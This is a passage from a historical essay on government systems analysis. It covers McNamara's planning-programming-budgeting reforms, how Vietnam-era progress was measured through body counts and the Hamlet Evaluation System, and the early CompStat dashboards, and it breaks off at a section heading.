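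It is unclear how much the calculation changed McNamara's mind. He used these figures in his January 1968 statement to Congress, after he had limited Minuteman to 1,000 missiles. His 1966 memorandum included a similar table, then secret, so he had such estimates earlier. But William Kaufmann, a RAND analyst who advised him, said in 1996 that assured destruction was "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily". If so, McNamara used the analysis mostly to defend a limit he already wanted. That still counts as use, because without the analysis he might have had to give the Air Force more.

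The limit also applied only to missiles, not warheads. In the 1966 memorandum, McNamara kept the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles but planned to put several warheads on 400 of them and to fit 31 submarines with Poseidon missiles. Each submarine carried 16 missiles, usually with about ten small warheads each, so the submarines alone could carry nearly 5,000 warheads.

### Weapons stopped and costs misjudged

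McNamara's analysts helped him resist some expensive projects. He restricted the B-70, a supersonic bomber, to prototypes, and in 1962 he cancelled Skybolt, a missile for launch from bombers, after test failures and rising costs. Other missiles could do the same job for less. But the cost comparisons did not include the effect on Britain, which had planned its own nuclear force around Skybolt, and cancelling it caused a crisis between the allies.

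Smaller savings came from questioning routine practice. In 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep 53% of the strategic bombers on alert, with 1.8 crews for each aircraft. McNamara recommended 43% and 1.5 crews. He expected these reductions, together with some changes to bases, to save about $1 billion over five years. He argued that a war would most likely follow a crisis, which would give the bombers time to prepare.

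The analysts also corrected an assumption of 1950s American strategy, that the Soviet bloc had overwhelmingly larger armies. Enthoven told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that sceptics had wondered how the Soviets could have such a vast army when their population was not much larger than America's. His office counted soldiers and equipment instead of divisions, and found that Soviet divisions were much smaller than American ones and that many were understrength. As with the missile gap, a more careful count made the threat look smaller. The finding supported McNamara's case for stronger conventional forces, since it suggested that NATO had a chance of defending Europe without nuclear weapons.

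Analysis influenced the decision on missile defence but did not settle it. The Systems Analysis Office found that a nuclear war would kill very large numbers of Americans whether the country defended no cities, 25 or 52. The Soviets could respond to a defence by adding missiles, and McNamara told Johnson that it was probably not feasible to keep deaths very low whatever the Soviet response. In September 1967 he again argued against a heavy system but announced a light one, officially to defend against China. His 1966 memorandum had included a light defence among the options, but many historians think Johnson wanted it mainly to satisfy Congress and the Joint Chiefs before an election.

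The TFX, later called the F-111, was McNamara's best-known failure. In 1961 he ordered the Air Force and the Navy to jointly develop one aircraft, hoping to save about $1 billion. The Air Force wanted a heavy aircraft that could fly fast at low level, while the Navy wanted a lighter one that could circle over a fleet for hours and land on a carrier. Military evaluators preferred Boeing's design, but McNamara chose General Dynamics's because its two versions would share more parts and because he distrusted Boeing's cost estimates.

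The Navy's version was too heavy, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968. Each F-111 cost roughly three times the original estimate, and General Dynamics built fewer than 600 of the more than 1,700 planned. The New York Review of Books, covering Richard Nixon's first defence budget in 1969, called the aircraft "one of McNamara's most costly misjudgments".

The TFX's failure seems to have begun with too little systems analysis, though critics often blame the method itself. When congressional auditors asked for the cost studies behind the choice of contractor, they found that McNamara had relied mostly on his rough judgement. A proper study would have had to estimate how much weight and performance each service would lose by sharing a design. McNamara's confidence in his own figures may have been part of the problem, and his method did not correct for it.

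Forecasts failed in ordinary programmes too. By late 1968 the C-5A, a giant transport aircraft, was heading for an overrun of about $2 billion. Estimates of Soviet forces were also wrong. The 1966 memorandum forecast that the Soviets would have between 660 and 1,000 intercontinental missiles in 1971, but they had more than 1,300. The forecasts of 1960 had been far too high, so analysts may have overcorrected. The error did not overturn McNamara's main conclusion, because extra Soviet missiles posed little threat to submarines at sea.

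### Johnson extends the system to civilian agencies

In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered most large civilian agencies to adopt PPBS. They had to define their objectives, group their spending by objective, and send multiyear plans and studies of alternatives to the Bureau of the Budget. Most had very few people who could do this, whereas McNamara had been able to hire from a research institute that had worked on defense problems for more than a decade.

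The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had some of the most capable analysts outside the Pentagon. In 1966 they compared programmes against disease and injury. They counted as benefits the medical costs avoided and the earnings of people who would otherwise have fallen ill or died. Breast cancer and tuberculosis programmes returned almost the same amount for each dollar spent, about $4.50 and $4.40. But the breast cancer programme cost about $7,700 for each death it prevented, and the tuberculosis programme about $22,800. The choice between them therefore depended on whether an official wanted to save lives or raise national income. Counting earnings also gave less weight to old people and to women who worked at home.

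This is close to the main objection of Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley. In *PPBS*, Wildavsky (1967) began with "pure efficiency", in which someone else sets the objective and a technician finds the cheapest way to meet it. In "mixed efficiency", the analyst changes the objective to suit the money available, so someone unelected helps to decide the government's aims. Wildavsky thought budgets were mostly settlements between people who wanted different things, and analysts cannot calculate whose wishes should count.

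He also doubted that agencies could do the work. He argued that nobody knew how to express everything a department did as a set of objectives with costs and effects attached, so officials produced large amounts of paper that their superiors did not use. They had little reason to do otherwise, because Congress still voted money by the old categories and its committees dealt with individual agencies.

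Defenders of the method accepted much of this. Enthoven and Smith argued that analysis should inform judgement, not replace it, and should make assumptions open to challenge. Charles Schultze, Johnson's budget director when the system began, agreed that politics had to settle conflicts over values. He wanted analysts to argue for efficiency in the bargaining, because every other interest already had an advocate.

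Schultze's reply works well against the complaint about values. The warhead table showed McNamara's judgement about destruction, and anyone who disagreed with 25% could see what another figure required. The reply is weaker against the complaint about paper, because an analyst cannot argue for efficiency if nobody with authority is listening.

In 1968 Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse examined 16 civilian agencies for the Bureau of the Budget and found that most of them planned and budgeted much as they had before. The Planning-Programming-Budgeting System had done better where the agency head wanted analysis and asked for it. In June 1971 the Nixon administration told agencies they no longer had to submit the programme documents. The budget scholar Allen Schick wrote in 1973 that the system had failed because it never became part of officials' routines for putting a budget together.

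### Did budget decisions improve?

Pentagon leaders clearly used the analysis. According to American Heritage's introduction to an interview with Enthoven, the analysts contributed to important spending decisions, though they made enemies, partly through youth and an occasional lack of tact. The Air Force's share of the defence budget was close to half in 1959 and has not exceeded 39% since 1965, according to *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008), a memoir by an Air Force general and analyst. This shift is consistent with the department having begun to compare the services' weapons with one another, but Kennedy had wanted stronger conventional forces before any analyst recommended them, and the Vietnam War required a larger army.

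Cost estimates allow a rare comparison of weapons programmes before and after McNamara introduced his methods. In 1971 Robert Perry and colleagues at RAND compared programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, adjusting for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons bought. A typical programme of the 1960s still cost about 40% more than its estimate, but the estimates were about 25% less optimistic than those of the 1950s. McNamara's methods probably account for only part of the improvement, because contractors in the 1960s may also have attempted smaller technical advances, whose costs are easier to estimate.

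Nobody has comparable evidence on whether the country got a better defence for its money. The forces McNamara bought for a nuclear war never fought one, and deterrence might have worked as well with half or twice as many missiles. His conventional forces did fight in Vietnam, where his reliance on numbers did lasting damage to his reputation and his analysts'.

The strongest argument that decisions improved is that comparing Minuteman with Polaris let the secretary consider a better question than the separate budgets had allowed. By the definition of decision quality used earlier, a secretary who sees that table is better placed to choose well, whatever happens afterwards. Some choices therefore probably improved, particularly those between weapons with the same job, but this argument gives no way to measure by how much.

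### What remains

The Pentagon kept PPBS when the civilian agencies gave it up. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary, let the services propose their own programmes within spending limits and had the analysts review them. The department still projects its spending over five years, and its Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office does much of what Enthoven's office did. The current office also makes its own cost estimates for major weapons, so that decisions do not depend only on figures from the service that wants the weapon.

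Civilian departments kept many of their analysts after they stopped filling in the forms. In *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, Radin traces government policy analysis to the Pentagon system and writes that its founders expected the units to sit at the top of an organisation and serve its senior executives. Later, analysts spread through the lower levels of agencies and into outside groups, where they often worked for opposing sides of an argument. This was closer to what Schultze had wanted than to Johnson's original order.

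By the 2020s the main complaint about the defence budgeting system was that it was slow. Officials had to start work on a budget about two years before they could spend the money, which made it hard to take up new technology such as cheap drones. In March 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing the system with a "Defense Resourcing System". The commission wanted to let the department move more money without asking Congress first. It also wanted to group spending by military capability, because the budget that Congress voted on was still organised mainly by service and type of purchase, which McNamara had tried to change in 1961.

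In January 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to carry out many of the recommendations, though several needed Congress to give up some of its detailed control. In August 2025 the department abolished its separate joint process for approving weapons requirements and created a board to match money directly to the most urgent military problems. Neither step ended the yearly cycle of planning, programming and budgeting. Faster budgeting would let leaders act sooner on what they learn but leave analysts less time to compare weapons.

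## Measuring progress in Vietnam, 1964 to 1973

Nobody in Washington could easily tell how the American war in South Vietnam was going. The insurgents, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, mostly lived among the villagers, and regular troops from North Vietnam fought beside them. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) compares the war with Normandy in 1944, where generals could measure their progress by the ground they had taken and the troops they had ashore. In Vietnam, the Americans could take a hill, leave it, and find the enemy back there a month later.

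In *Are We Winning?*, a history of how the US military has assessed its operations, Mushen and Schroden (2014) name three main products of the effort to measure progress in Vietnam: counts of enemy dead, the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), and the Southeast Asia Analysis Reports, a Pentagon periodical. They judge the process highly unreliable. Many people have gone further and argued that bad numbers, produced by poor collection and analysis, misled US leaders. Others reply that the leaders had sound, pessimistic analysis from early on and set it aside.

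Distorted reports had already misled Washington once. In December 1963 McNamara told President Johnson that the situation in the countryside had been getting worse since July, and that Washington had not realised how much because of "undue dependence on distorted Vietnamese reporting". The systems that followed relied more on Americans in the field.

### The body count

At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, set goals for General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces in Vietnam. According to Daddis, one goal was to have more of the population living in secure areas. Another was to wear down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field, and Westmoreland thought this had to come first. Officials called the moment when enemy losses overtook recruitment the "crossover point".

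Nobody could count the enemy's recruits, though soldiers could count bodies after a battle. A modest error in either number could reverse the conclusion about whether the enemy's forces were growing or shrinking. Suppose the enemy could replace 1,600 people a week and American units reported killing 2,000. The enemy's forces would seem to be shrinking by 400 a week. If 30% of the reported dead were civilians or had been made up, those forces would actually be growing by 200 a week.

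Even an accurate casualty count could mislead. In the autumn of 1966, American forces went into Tay Ninh province, near the Cambodian border, to destroy the Viet Cong's 9th Division. During the operation, named Attleboro, aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. In the fighting of 6 November, the Americans inflicted 170 casualties and had one man killed and 23 wounded. General William DePuy, who had taken charge of the battle, was very satisfied with the operation's results. The following February, American troops returned to the same area to look for the same division.

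The body count also gave units a reason to kill people who might not be combatants, or to report killings that had not happened. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, cite a 1970 internal report by the army's general counsel that found "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that emphasis on the body count encouraged troops to break the rules protecting civilians. In a survey of generals who had commanded in Vietnam, only 19% said that troops had carefully followed those rules before the My Lai massacre became public in late 1969. More than half said that units often inflated the count.

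Daddis thinks historians exaggerate when they write that the army measured success only by body counts, since it tried many other measures. But its commanders favoured some measures over others, such as the ratio of enemy to American deaths and the amount of ammunition fired. The US Marines, who commanded the northernmost region, paid more attention to their work with local militias and to building schools and roads. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the two commands. On the Marine side, the Viet Cong attacked less often, and residents thought better of both the Americans and their own government. The two services also used different methods, so this comparison cannot isolate the harm done by counting bodies.

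### The dispute over enemy strength

In 1967 the American command in Saigon put enemy strength at just under 300,000 in its "order of battle," a list of the enemy's units and their strength. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst working from captured documents, thought the figure might be 500,000 or more. Much of the difference came from part-time village militia, who seldom left home but laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed Americans.

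The command had a reasonable argument for leaving the militia out of the count, since they could not take part in an offensive, but it also worried about publicity. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, cabled Washington, "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," and warned that reporters would seize on a jump from 299,000 to more than 420,000 and draw a gloomy conclusion.

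The CIA gave way in September 1967. The joint estimate that November put the enemy's military force at 223,000 to 248,000. It listed political organisers separately and mentioned the militia without estimating its size.

The choice of estimate for enemy strength mattered for a strategy of attrition, especially since the body count could include dead militiamen. At 2,000 deaths a week, the enemy would lose 104,000 people a year, which is 44% of a force of 235,000 but only 21% of a force of 500,000.

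In 1982 a CBS documentary accused Westmoreland of conspiring to hide the enemy's true strength. He sued for libel and dropped the case in 1985, before the jury decided it. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser in 1967, later said the president had known of the dispute. If so, the lower number may have misled the public more than it misled Johnson.

### Rating eleven thousand hamlets

In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a computerised system to measure progress in the countryside. Belcher writes in *Sensing, Territory, Population* that a paper system used by the Marines had impressed McNamara. A team of three designed the computerised system in two weeks to meet McNamara's deadline of 1 January 1967.

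HES depended on the American adviser in each of South Vietnam's 235 districts, usually an army officer who worked alongside the Vietnamese district chief. Every month he graded each hamlet in his district. The first version covered 11,355 hamlets, or about 48 for each adviser.

His worksheet covered six factors: Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, the hamlet's defences, local government, health and education, and the economy. Each had three indicators, which he graded from E (worst) to A (best). These were the standards for two of the 18 indicators, in shortened form:

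| Grade | Education | Economic improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least 90% of children attend a full primary school; adults can learn to read; older pupils have access to further schooling | Most programmes well advanced, in response to popular demand |
| B | Full primary school within reach; at least 90% enrolled, perhaps attending irregularly | More advanced programmes begun; more people taking part |
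| C | Permanent classrooms within reach, but at least 25% of children not enrolled | Basic programmes under way; people interested |
| D | Part-time teaching only, or classrooms standing unused | Some planning; few programmes begun |
| E | No government schooling; village elders or a priest may teach | None |

The adviser also answered questions about particular problems, such as Viet Cong taxes, refugees, drinking water and misconduct by friendly troops. He did not grade hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled, which were marked V in the system.

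In Saigon, operators put each hamlet's results on a punch card with room for 80 characters. A computer counted an A as 5 points and an E as 1, and averaged the 18 indicators to give the hamlet a single letter grade. A mapping program from Harvard then printed the grades on a map of South Vietnam.

The average could hide poor security. A hamlet with a D on all nine security indicators and a B on the other nine would score (9 × 2 + 9 × 4) ÷ 18 = 3, which is a C. Officials commonly counted people in A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure, so they would have included this hamlet's residents. Few hamlets can have had such uneven scores, but in the published totals, better scores for schools and wells offset some of the low scores for Viet Cong activity.

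### The army's field test

In the summer of 1967 the US Army hired a private company, the Simulmatics Corporation, to test the ratings. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes how teams of American officers and civilian analysts interviewed advisers in 40 districts, promising them anonymity. Separately, students from Saigon University questioned 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets across 28 of those districts. The analysts used the answers to produce three sets of grades on the HES scale, one from the residents' answers, one from the hamlet chiefs' answers, and one from their own judgement of the two.

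They then calculated the correlation between the advisers' grades and each set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Grades compared with the advisers' | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs' | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts' | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents' | 0.07 | – | – |

Pool and colleagues concluded that HES was a reasonably reliable way to estimate trends in security, though less reliable on development. Part of their evidence was that most grades came within one letter of each other. This is weak evidence for the residents' grades, which fell within one letter of the adviser's in 69% of hamlets. Chance alone would have produced 67%, because so many hamlets were graded B or C.

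The poor match with residents may reflect problems with the interviews as much as errors by the advisers. Villagers may not have wanted to discuss the Viet Cong with strangers, and the students' questions covered only 16 of the 35 HES topics. The better match with hamlet chiefs is also hard to interpret. Three-quarters of the advisers used the district chief as a source and nearly half used village and hamlet chiefs, so an adviser and a chief could agree because the adviser was repeating what Vietnamese officials had told him. Pool and colleagues said they were testing whether observers agreed with one another, not whether the observers were right.

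The sample also included no hamlets rated E or V, because they were too dangerous for the interviewers to visit. The advisers had the same difficulty. Of the 11 who considered their districts insecure, seven had visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 in the safest districts.

Advisers also made plain mistakes. Some gave a hamlet an E for medical care because no mobile medical team had visited, although a good government clinic was five kilometres away. The full instructions allowed a higher grade, but those advisers had read only the short version on the worksheet.

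The advisers tended to be optimistic. Their average grade was more than one letter above the analysts' in seven of the 28 districts, and more than one letter below in only one. Knowing Vietnamese seemed to help. Of the 16 advisers who knew some, 14 came within one letter of the analysts' grades, compared with six of the 12 who knew none. The numbers are small, and officers who had learned Vietnamese may have differed in other ways.

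### Did advisers feel pressed to show progress?

Pool and colleagues found little sign of pressure on the advisers' ratings. Only one of the 40 advisers said his ratings depended at all on how he thought his superior would receive them. Two said a Vietnamese district chief had pressed them over a rating, without success. The officers who wrote the advisers' performance reports all denied judging the advisers by their hamlets' grades.

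The interviews were anonymous, which gives these answers some weight, but an officer might not admit, or even notice, that he preferred good news. Pool and colleagues also examined how ratings changed during an adviser's tour, and thought the changes too small to suggest a push to report progress. Yet in their figures for 16 provinces, upward monthly changes outnumber downward ones by more than five to one. Conditions may have been improving in 1967, and a revision of the form in May makes the changes harder to interpret. Pool and colleagues acknowledged that some declines might be going unreported.

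David Donovan, who served in Vietnam, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers filled in the forms hastily or left them to subordinates, and made the answers more positive over time to fake progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, because the scores they studied, mostly from 1970 onward, tended to get worse.

The field test also found that almost nobody used the ratings at three of the four regional headquarters. A major or captain usually read the report and drew on it for briefings. Senior officers found it too bulky, and some said they could not learn what they needed to know about this kind of war from computer records. Advisers seldom got anything useful back from the data they had sent in. HES therefore served mainly to inform officials in Saigon and Washington, who were the least able to check it.

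### The Bayesian redesign

Studies in 1968 had shown that advisers' impressions did not always match conditions, so the Pentagon had a consulting firm design a new version. After a trial in the second half of 1969, it came into use in 1970. Advisers now answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer worked out the grades that advisers had previously chosen themselves. One question asked whether the village had uncultivated farmland and, if so, whether bad security was the main reason.

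The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels. NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, the US National Archives' guide to the surviving files, names them all, from enemy military presence and law enforcement to public health and land tenure. For each submodel the computer began by assuming that a hamlet was equally likely to belong to any of five classes, and updated this with every answer:

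$$P(k\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)\;\propto\;\frac{1}{5}\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(a_j\mid k),\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,P(k\mid a_1,\dots,a_n)$$

Here *k* is the class, from 5 for A to 1 for E, the *a*'s are the answers, and *S* is the score.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an adviser reports that enemy soldiers entered the hamlet at night. This happens in 2% of A hamlets, 10% of Bs, 30% of Cs, 60% of Ds and 80% of Es. The score is then about 1.9, which rounds to a D. He also reports that the hamlet chief sleeps at home, which is true in 95% of A hamlets, 90% of Bs, 70% of Cs, 40% of Ds and 10% of Es. Both answers together give a score of about 2.6, which rounds to a C.

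The probabilities used in the method came from a survey of officers, who were told they would help design "a Bayesian processor". Their estimates varied widely. The designers threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest. The method also treated each answer about a hamlet as separate evidence, so one attack could count against that hamlet several times if several questions covered its effects.

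Even so, the new version was harder to manipulate. The probabilities were secret, so an adviser who wanted a B for his hamlet could not easily work out which answers would produce it. He could still lie, but only about a specific fact, such as whether a school was open.

### Quiet hamlets

*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) later used the HES files to study the war itself, and found that killings of civilians depended on which side controlled a place and how firmly. The Viet Cong killed selected individuals mostly where they were dominant but not in full control. American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mostly where the insurgents were strongest. There was less violence of either kind in the most evenly contested places.

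So a quiet month did not necessarily mean that a hamlet was secure. It might be quiet because the government held it firmly, or because neither side was strong enough there to know whom to kill. HES covered Viet Cong political activity as well as attacks, but advisers could detect attacks more easily than secret committees.

### How the scores guided bombs

From 1970, officers planning air strikes had the new scores, and air force histories list hamlet security among the factors they considered when allocating bombing missions each week. It is hard to judge the bombing's effect by simply comparing bombed hamlets with others, because planners bombed places where the insurgents were already strong. The bombed hamlets would look worse even if the bombing had no effect.

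Dell and Querubin used the way scores were rounded to get around this problem. The computer rounded each submodel's score to a whole number, then combined the whole numbers, two or three at a time, into one security grade. A submodel score of 4.51 became a 5 and a score of 4.49 became a 4, which could lower the final grade from A to B. Two almost identical hamlets could therefore get different grades, and planners saw only the grade. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army post in Washington, and used them to recalculate the unrounded scores, so they could compare hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it.

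In the next quarter, hamlets just below a threshold had air or artillery strikes near homes in more months than hamlets just above it. The difference was 5.4 percentage points, against an average of 28% of months. Over the rest of the American war, the difference was 4.4 points, against an average of 26%. The two groups had been much alike beforehand. In 1969, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a threshold made no difference. Falling below a threshold also did not affect where ground troops operated, so the later differences between the groups probably came from the strikes.

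To estimate what the strikes did, Dell and Querubin divided the difference in an outcome by the difference in strikes. Hamlets just below a threshold were about 4.5 points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad in their village. Dividing 4.5 by 4.4 gives an effect of about 1.03 for going from no strikes to strikes every month. For an average amount of bombing, the effect is 1.03 × 26, or about 27 points. They obtained the other estimates in the same way:

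| Outcome | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Guerrilla squad in the village | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | +25 |
| Armed Viet Cong present | +15 |
| Viet Cong attack on officials, local forces or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Access to primary school | −16 |
| Taking part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

These estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 points to nearly 50. They also apply only to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly lower grade. The effects may have been different in hamlets that planners would have bombed anyway because they had good intelligence about a target. Most of the outcome data come from HES itself, although military records and opinion surveys show effects in the same direction.

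The evidence that bombing made hamlets less secure, rather than more, is fairly convincing. The loss of security lowered a hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

Hamlets with low scores were generally less secure, and the system correctly recorded the decline after the bombing. The planners' mistake was to think that bombing would help. More accurate scores would only have helped them target insecure hamlets more precisely. The Pentagon had records of the damage on its own computers, but apparently nobody used them at the time to test whether the bombing worked.

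### The pessimists

Some analysis of the war was pessimistic even before HES existed. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran several war games called Sigma, in which officials played the leaders of the countries involved. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, took part in the September game. The American side bombed North Vietnam in steps, expecting it to stop supporting the insurgents. The players representing North Vietnam sent more troops south, and the Americans faced a larger war with less support at home. A game in April had gone much the same way.

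A war game is weak evidence about an enemy, because the Americans playing the North Vietnamese were guessing what Hanoi would do. In this case they guessed well. Johnson began sustained bombing in March 1965, and North Vietnam responded by sending more troops south.

In April 1965 the director of the CIA, John McCone, warned that the United States would be mired in a jungle war it could not win. But he advised bombing the North much harder, not withdrawing. In August 1966 the agency completed a long study, at McNamara's request, of the Vietnamese communists' will to go on fighting. It concluded that the American effort then planned was unlikely to break that will in the near future.

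In November 1965 McNamara told Johnson that even with the extra troops he was recommending, there was a 50 percent chance of a stalemate at a higher level of fighting in early 1967. On 18 December he put the chance of a military solution at one in three or one in two. Johnson asked whether this meant that no military effort could guarantee victory. McNamara replied, "That's right. We have been too optimistic."

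The president therefore chose to send more troops after his defence secretary had told him they might well fail. The decision could still have been reasonable, depending on how much harm he thought losing South Vietnam would do. Suppose Johnson put that harm at 100 units and the harm of the war itself at 30. With a one-in-two chance of success, the expected harm of fighting on was 30 + 50 = 80, compared with 100 for giving up. With a one-in-three chance, it was about 97, still slightly better than giving up. But if losing South Vietnam would do only 60 units of harm, the expected harm of fighting on would be 60 at the better odds and 70 at the worse ones, and there would be no good reason to fight.

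The CIA had also analysed the likely consequences of defeat. In June 1964 its Board of National Estimates doubted that other countries in the region, with the possible exception of Cambodia, would quickly turn communist if South Vietnam and Laos fell. In September 1967 Richard Helms, the agency's director, sent Johnson a secret paper arguing that the United States could probably limit the damage from defeat. These papers did not persuade Johnson. He also feared what his opponents at home would do to a president who had lost a country to communism, and CIA estimates could not reassure him about that.

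The pessimists were not always right either. In the late 1960s the CIA badly underestimated how many weapons were reaching the Viet Cong through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, and the military command's estimates were more accurate. A president who always followed the CIA would have been wrong about this.

### Who controlled the enemy's losses?

In March 1967 Westmoreland asked for up to 200,000 troops beyond the roughly 470,000 Johnson had already authorised. Alain Enthoven's Systems Analysis Office studied reports of earlier battles to see whether more troops would kill more of the enemy. In a memorandum of May 1967, later printed in the Pentagon Papers, Enthoven told McNamara that the enemy had started the shooting in more than 90% of company-sized firefights, and that more than 80% had begun with a well-organised enemy attack.

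If the enemy chose when to fight, it could also roughly control its losses. Enthoven thought it could hold them to about 2,000 a week no matter how many American troops were in Vietnam. He expected the enemy to keep its losses low enough to bear indefinitely and to fight on until the American public gave up on the war.

He also worked out a case more favourable to Westmoreland. On the most optimistic assumptions, 200,000 more Americans would raise the enemy's losses to 3,700 a week, about 400 more than it could replace, and the war would take another ten years. Net losses of 400 a week over ten years come to about 208,000 people, so the estimate also depended on the size of the enemy force, which was disputed. If the force were twice that size, the war would take twenty years.

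This was the best analysis the office produced on the war, and it used the army's own reports. It showed that even an accurate body count would not support the conclusion Westmoreland wanted, and it left open whether the count was accurate. Mushen and Schroden group the Southeast Asia Analysis Reports, which Enthoven's office published, with the measures that failed. That seems unfair, because articles in the reports often cast doubt on the official indicators.

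Johnson approved only about 50,000 more troops that summer. Enthoven's argument probably helped McNamara resist the full request, though meeting it would also have required an unpopular call-up of the reserves. Johnson did not change the strategy, and Westmoreland kept trying to wear the enemy down.

### Claims of progress before Tet

In the autumn of 1967 support for the war was falling, and the administration tried to persuade Americans that the war was going well. Officials cited HES figures showing that about two-thirds of South Vietnamese lived in reasonably secure places. On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club that "the end begins to come into view". The new estimate of enemy strength, which left out the militia, appeared the same month.

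On 30 and 31 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked more than 100 towns and cities. They suffered very heavy losses and held almost none of what they took. By the body count it was an American victory. But the administration had told the public that the enemy was running out of strength, and after the attacks many people stopped believing it.

HES gave little warning of the offensive because it rated conditions in hamlets, while the attackers were preparing to bypass them and enter the towns. The share of the population it rated secure did fall by several points in February, so the system could still register a decline after its sponsors had staked their reputation on progress.

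The military then asked for about 206,000 more troops. Clark Clifford, who had just replaced McNamara, asked the generals how many would be enough and when the war would end, and they could not tell him. Enthoven's office argued, much as it had the previous May, that more troops would not change the result. The politics of the war had changed a great deal since then, and this time the audience was receptive. On 31 March Johnson announced that he would stop bombing most of North Vietnam and would not run for re-election, and he sent only a small part of the force the generals wanted.

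### Did systems analysis lose the war?

Critics have often said that the Pentagon's analysts lost Vietnam by treating it like an accounting problem. Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith replied in 1971 that their office had no say in strategy and little part in the war before 1967. They argued that Washington had supervised the war too little, and that the trouble was too little analysis rather than too much.

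Enthoven and Smith were right that their authority was limited. Westmoreland's command chose the strategy of attrition, and the Joint Chiefs resented civilian analysts who questioned it. If Johnson had accepted the analysts' main finding in May 1967, he would have had good reason to drop the strategy nine months before Tet. But Enthoven and Smith were also defending their own record, and their reply understates McNamara's responsibility. He brought the analysts into the Pentagon, asked for the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) and approved the goal of attrition, and he had more say over the war than anyone except the president.

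Misleading numbers cannot explain why the United States went to war in 1965. The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) did not yet exist, American forces had fought few battles that could produce body counts, and Johnson's advisers had told him that the effort might fail. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued more broadly in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that presidents mostly knew how poor the prospects were and did what they thought necessary to avoid losing. The choice to continue in 1966 and 1967 fits their account fairly well, although Johnson also heard a great deal of optimism, especially from Rostow and the command in Saigon.

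Body counts and hamlet security ratings explain more about how the Americans fought. Commanders whose superiors wanted high body counts went looking for enemy soldiers to kill, and planners with a list of insecure hamlets chose bombing targets from it. Officers well below the president made thousands of these decisions, and most of these officers had never seen a CIA estimate of Hanoi's will to fight.

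The 1967 publicity campaign does not fully fit either account, because officials chose which numbers to release in order to persuade others, though some may also have persuaded themselves.

By the early 1970s, HES rated only about 3% of hamlets as under Viet Cong control. That may have been roughly right, since the insurgents never fully recovered from their losses in 1968. But North Vietnam's regular army had taken over most of the fighting. In early 1969, President Nixon's staff sent the agencies a long list of questions about the war. The agencies disagreed on most of the answers, but they agreed that South Vietnam's forces could not defeat both the Viet Cong and a large North Vietnamese army without American combat support. The last American combat troops had left by the end of March 1973, and two years later North Vietnamese divisions with tanks took Saigon.

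## Dashboards and automatic monitoring, 1994 to 2026

The computers that graded South Vietnam's hamlets processed one round of reports a month. By the 1990s an ordinary office computer could give a manager last week's figures, and by the 2010s an inspector could send them from a village by phone. Governments began to show such figures on dashboards, which summarise the latest numbers in charts, tables and maps. They used dashboards mostly to supervise their own staff, as Washington had used railways in the nineteenth century. Economists have tested several of these systems with experiments or sharp before-and-after comparisons, so their effects are easier to establish than those of most earlier tools.

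### CompStat in New York

When William Bratton became New York's police commissioner in January 1994, headquarters compiled crime figures mainly for national statistics, and they were often months old. Bratton's deputy Jack Maple made each of the city's 76 precincts send in its figures every week. His staff mapped the crimes and compared each precinct's figures with those from the same weeks a year earlier. The police called the system CompStat.

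Every week, senior officers met at headquarters to question precinct commanders about their figures. A commander stood at a lectern while maps of his precinct appeared on a screen. If robberies had clustered around a subway station, Maple asked what time of day they happened, who was investigating and what the commander planned to do. The heads of the detective and narcotics squads attended and could promise help on the spot. When the commander's turn came again a few weeks later, the questioners checked what he had done. Bratton replaced more than half of the precinct commanders during his two years in the job.

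A commander who expected an hour of hostile questions about a map had good reason to study it before the meeting. Most information tools come with no such pressure to use them.

New York recorded 1,946 murders in 1993 and 633 in 1998, a fall of 67%, while murders in the United States as a whole fell by about 31%. Bratton gave CompStat much of the credit, and police departments across the country copied it. But murders in New York had already fallen by 13% between 1990 and 1993, the city had hired thousands more police officers, and the crack cocaine trade was shrinking. In 2005 the criminologists Richard Rosenfeld, Robert Fornango and Eric Baumer compared New York with other large American cities and found that its fall in homicide was not significantly different from theirs, after allowing for factors such as police numbers and imprisonment. A test on a single city can easily miss a real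 effect, so CompStat may have helped, but nobody has shown by how much.

### Downgraded crimes

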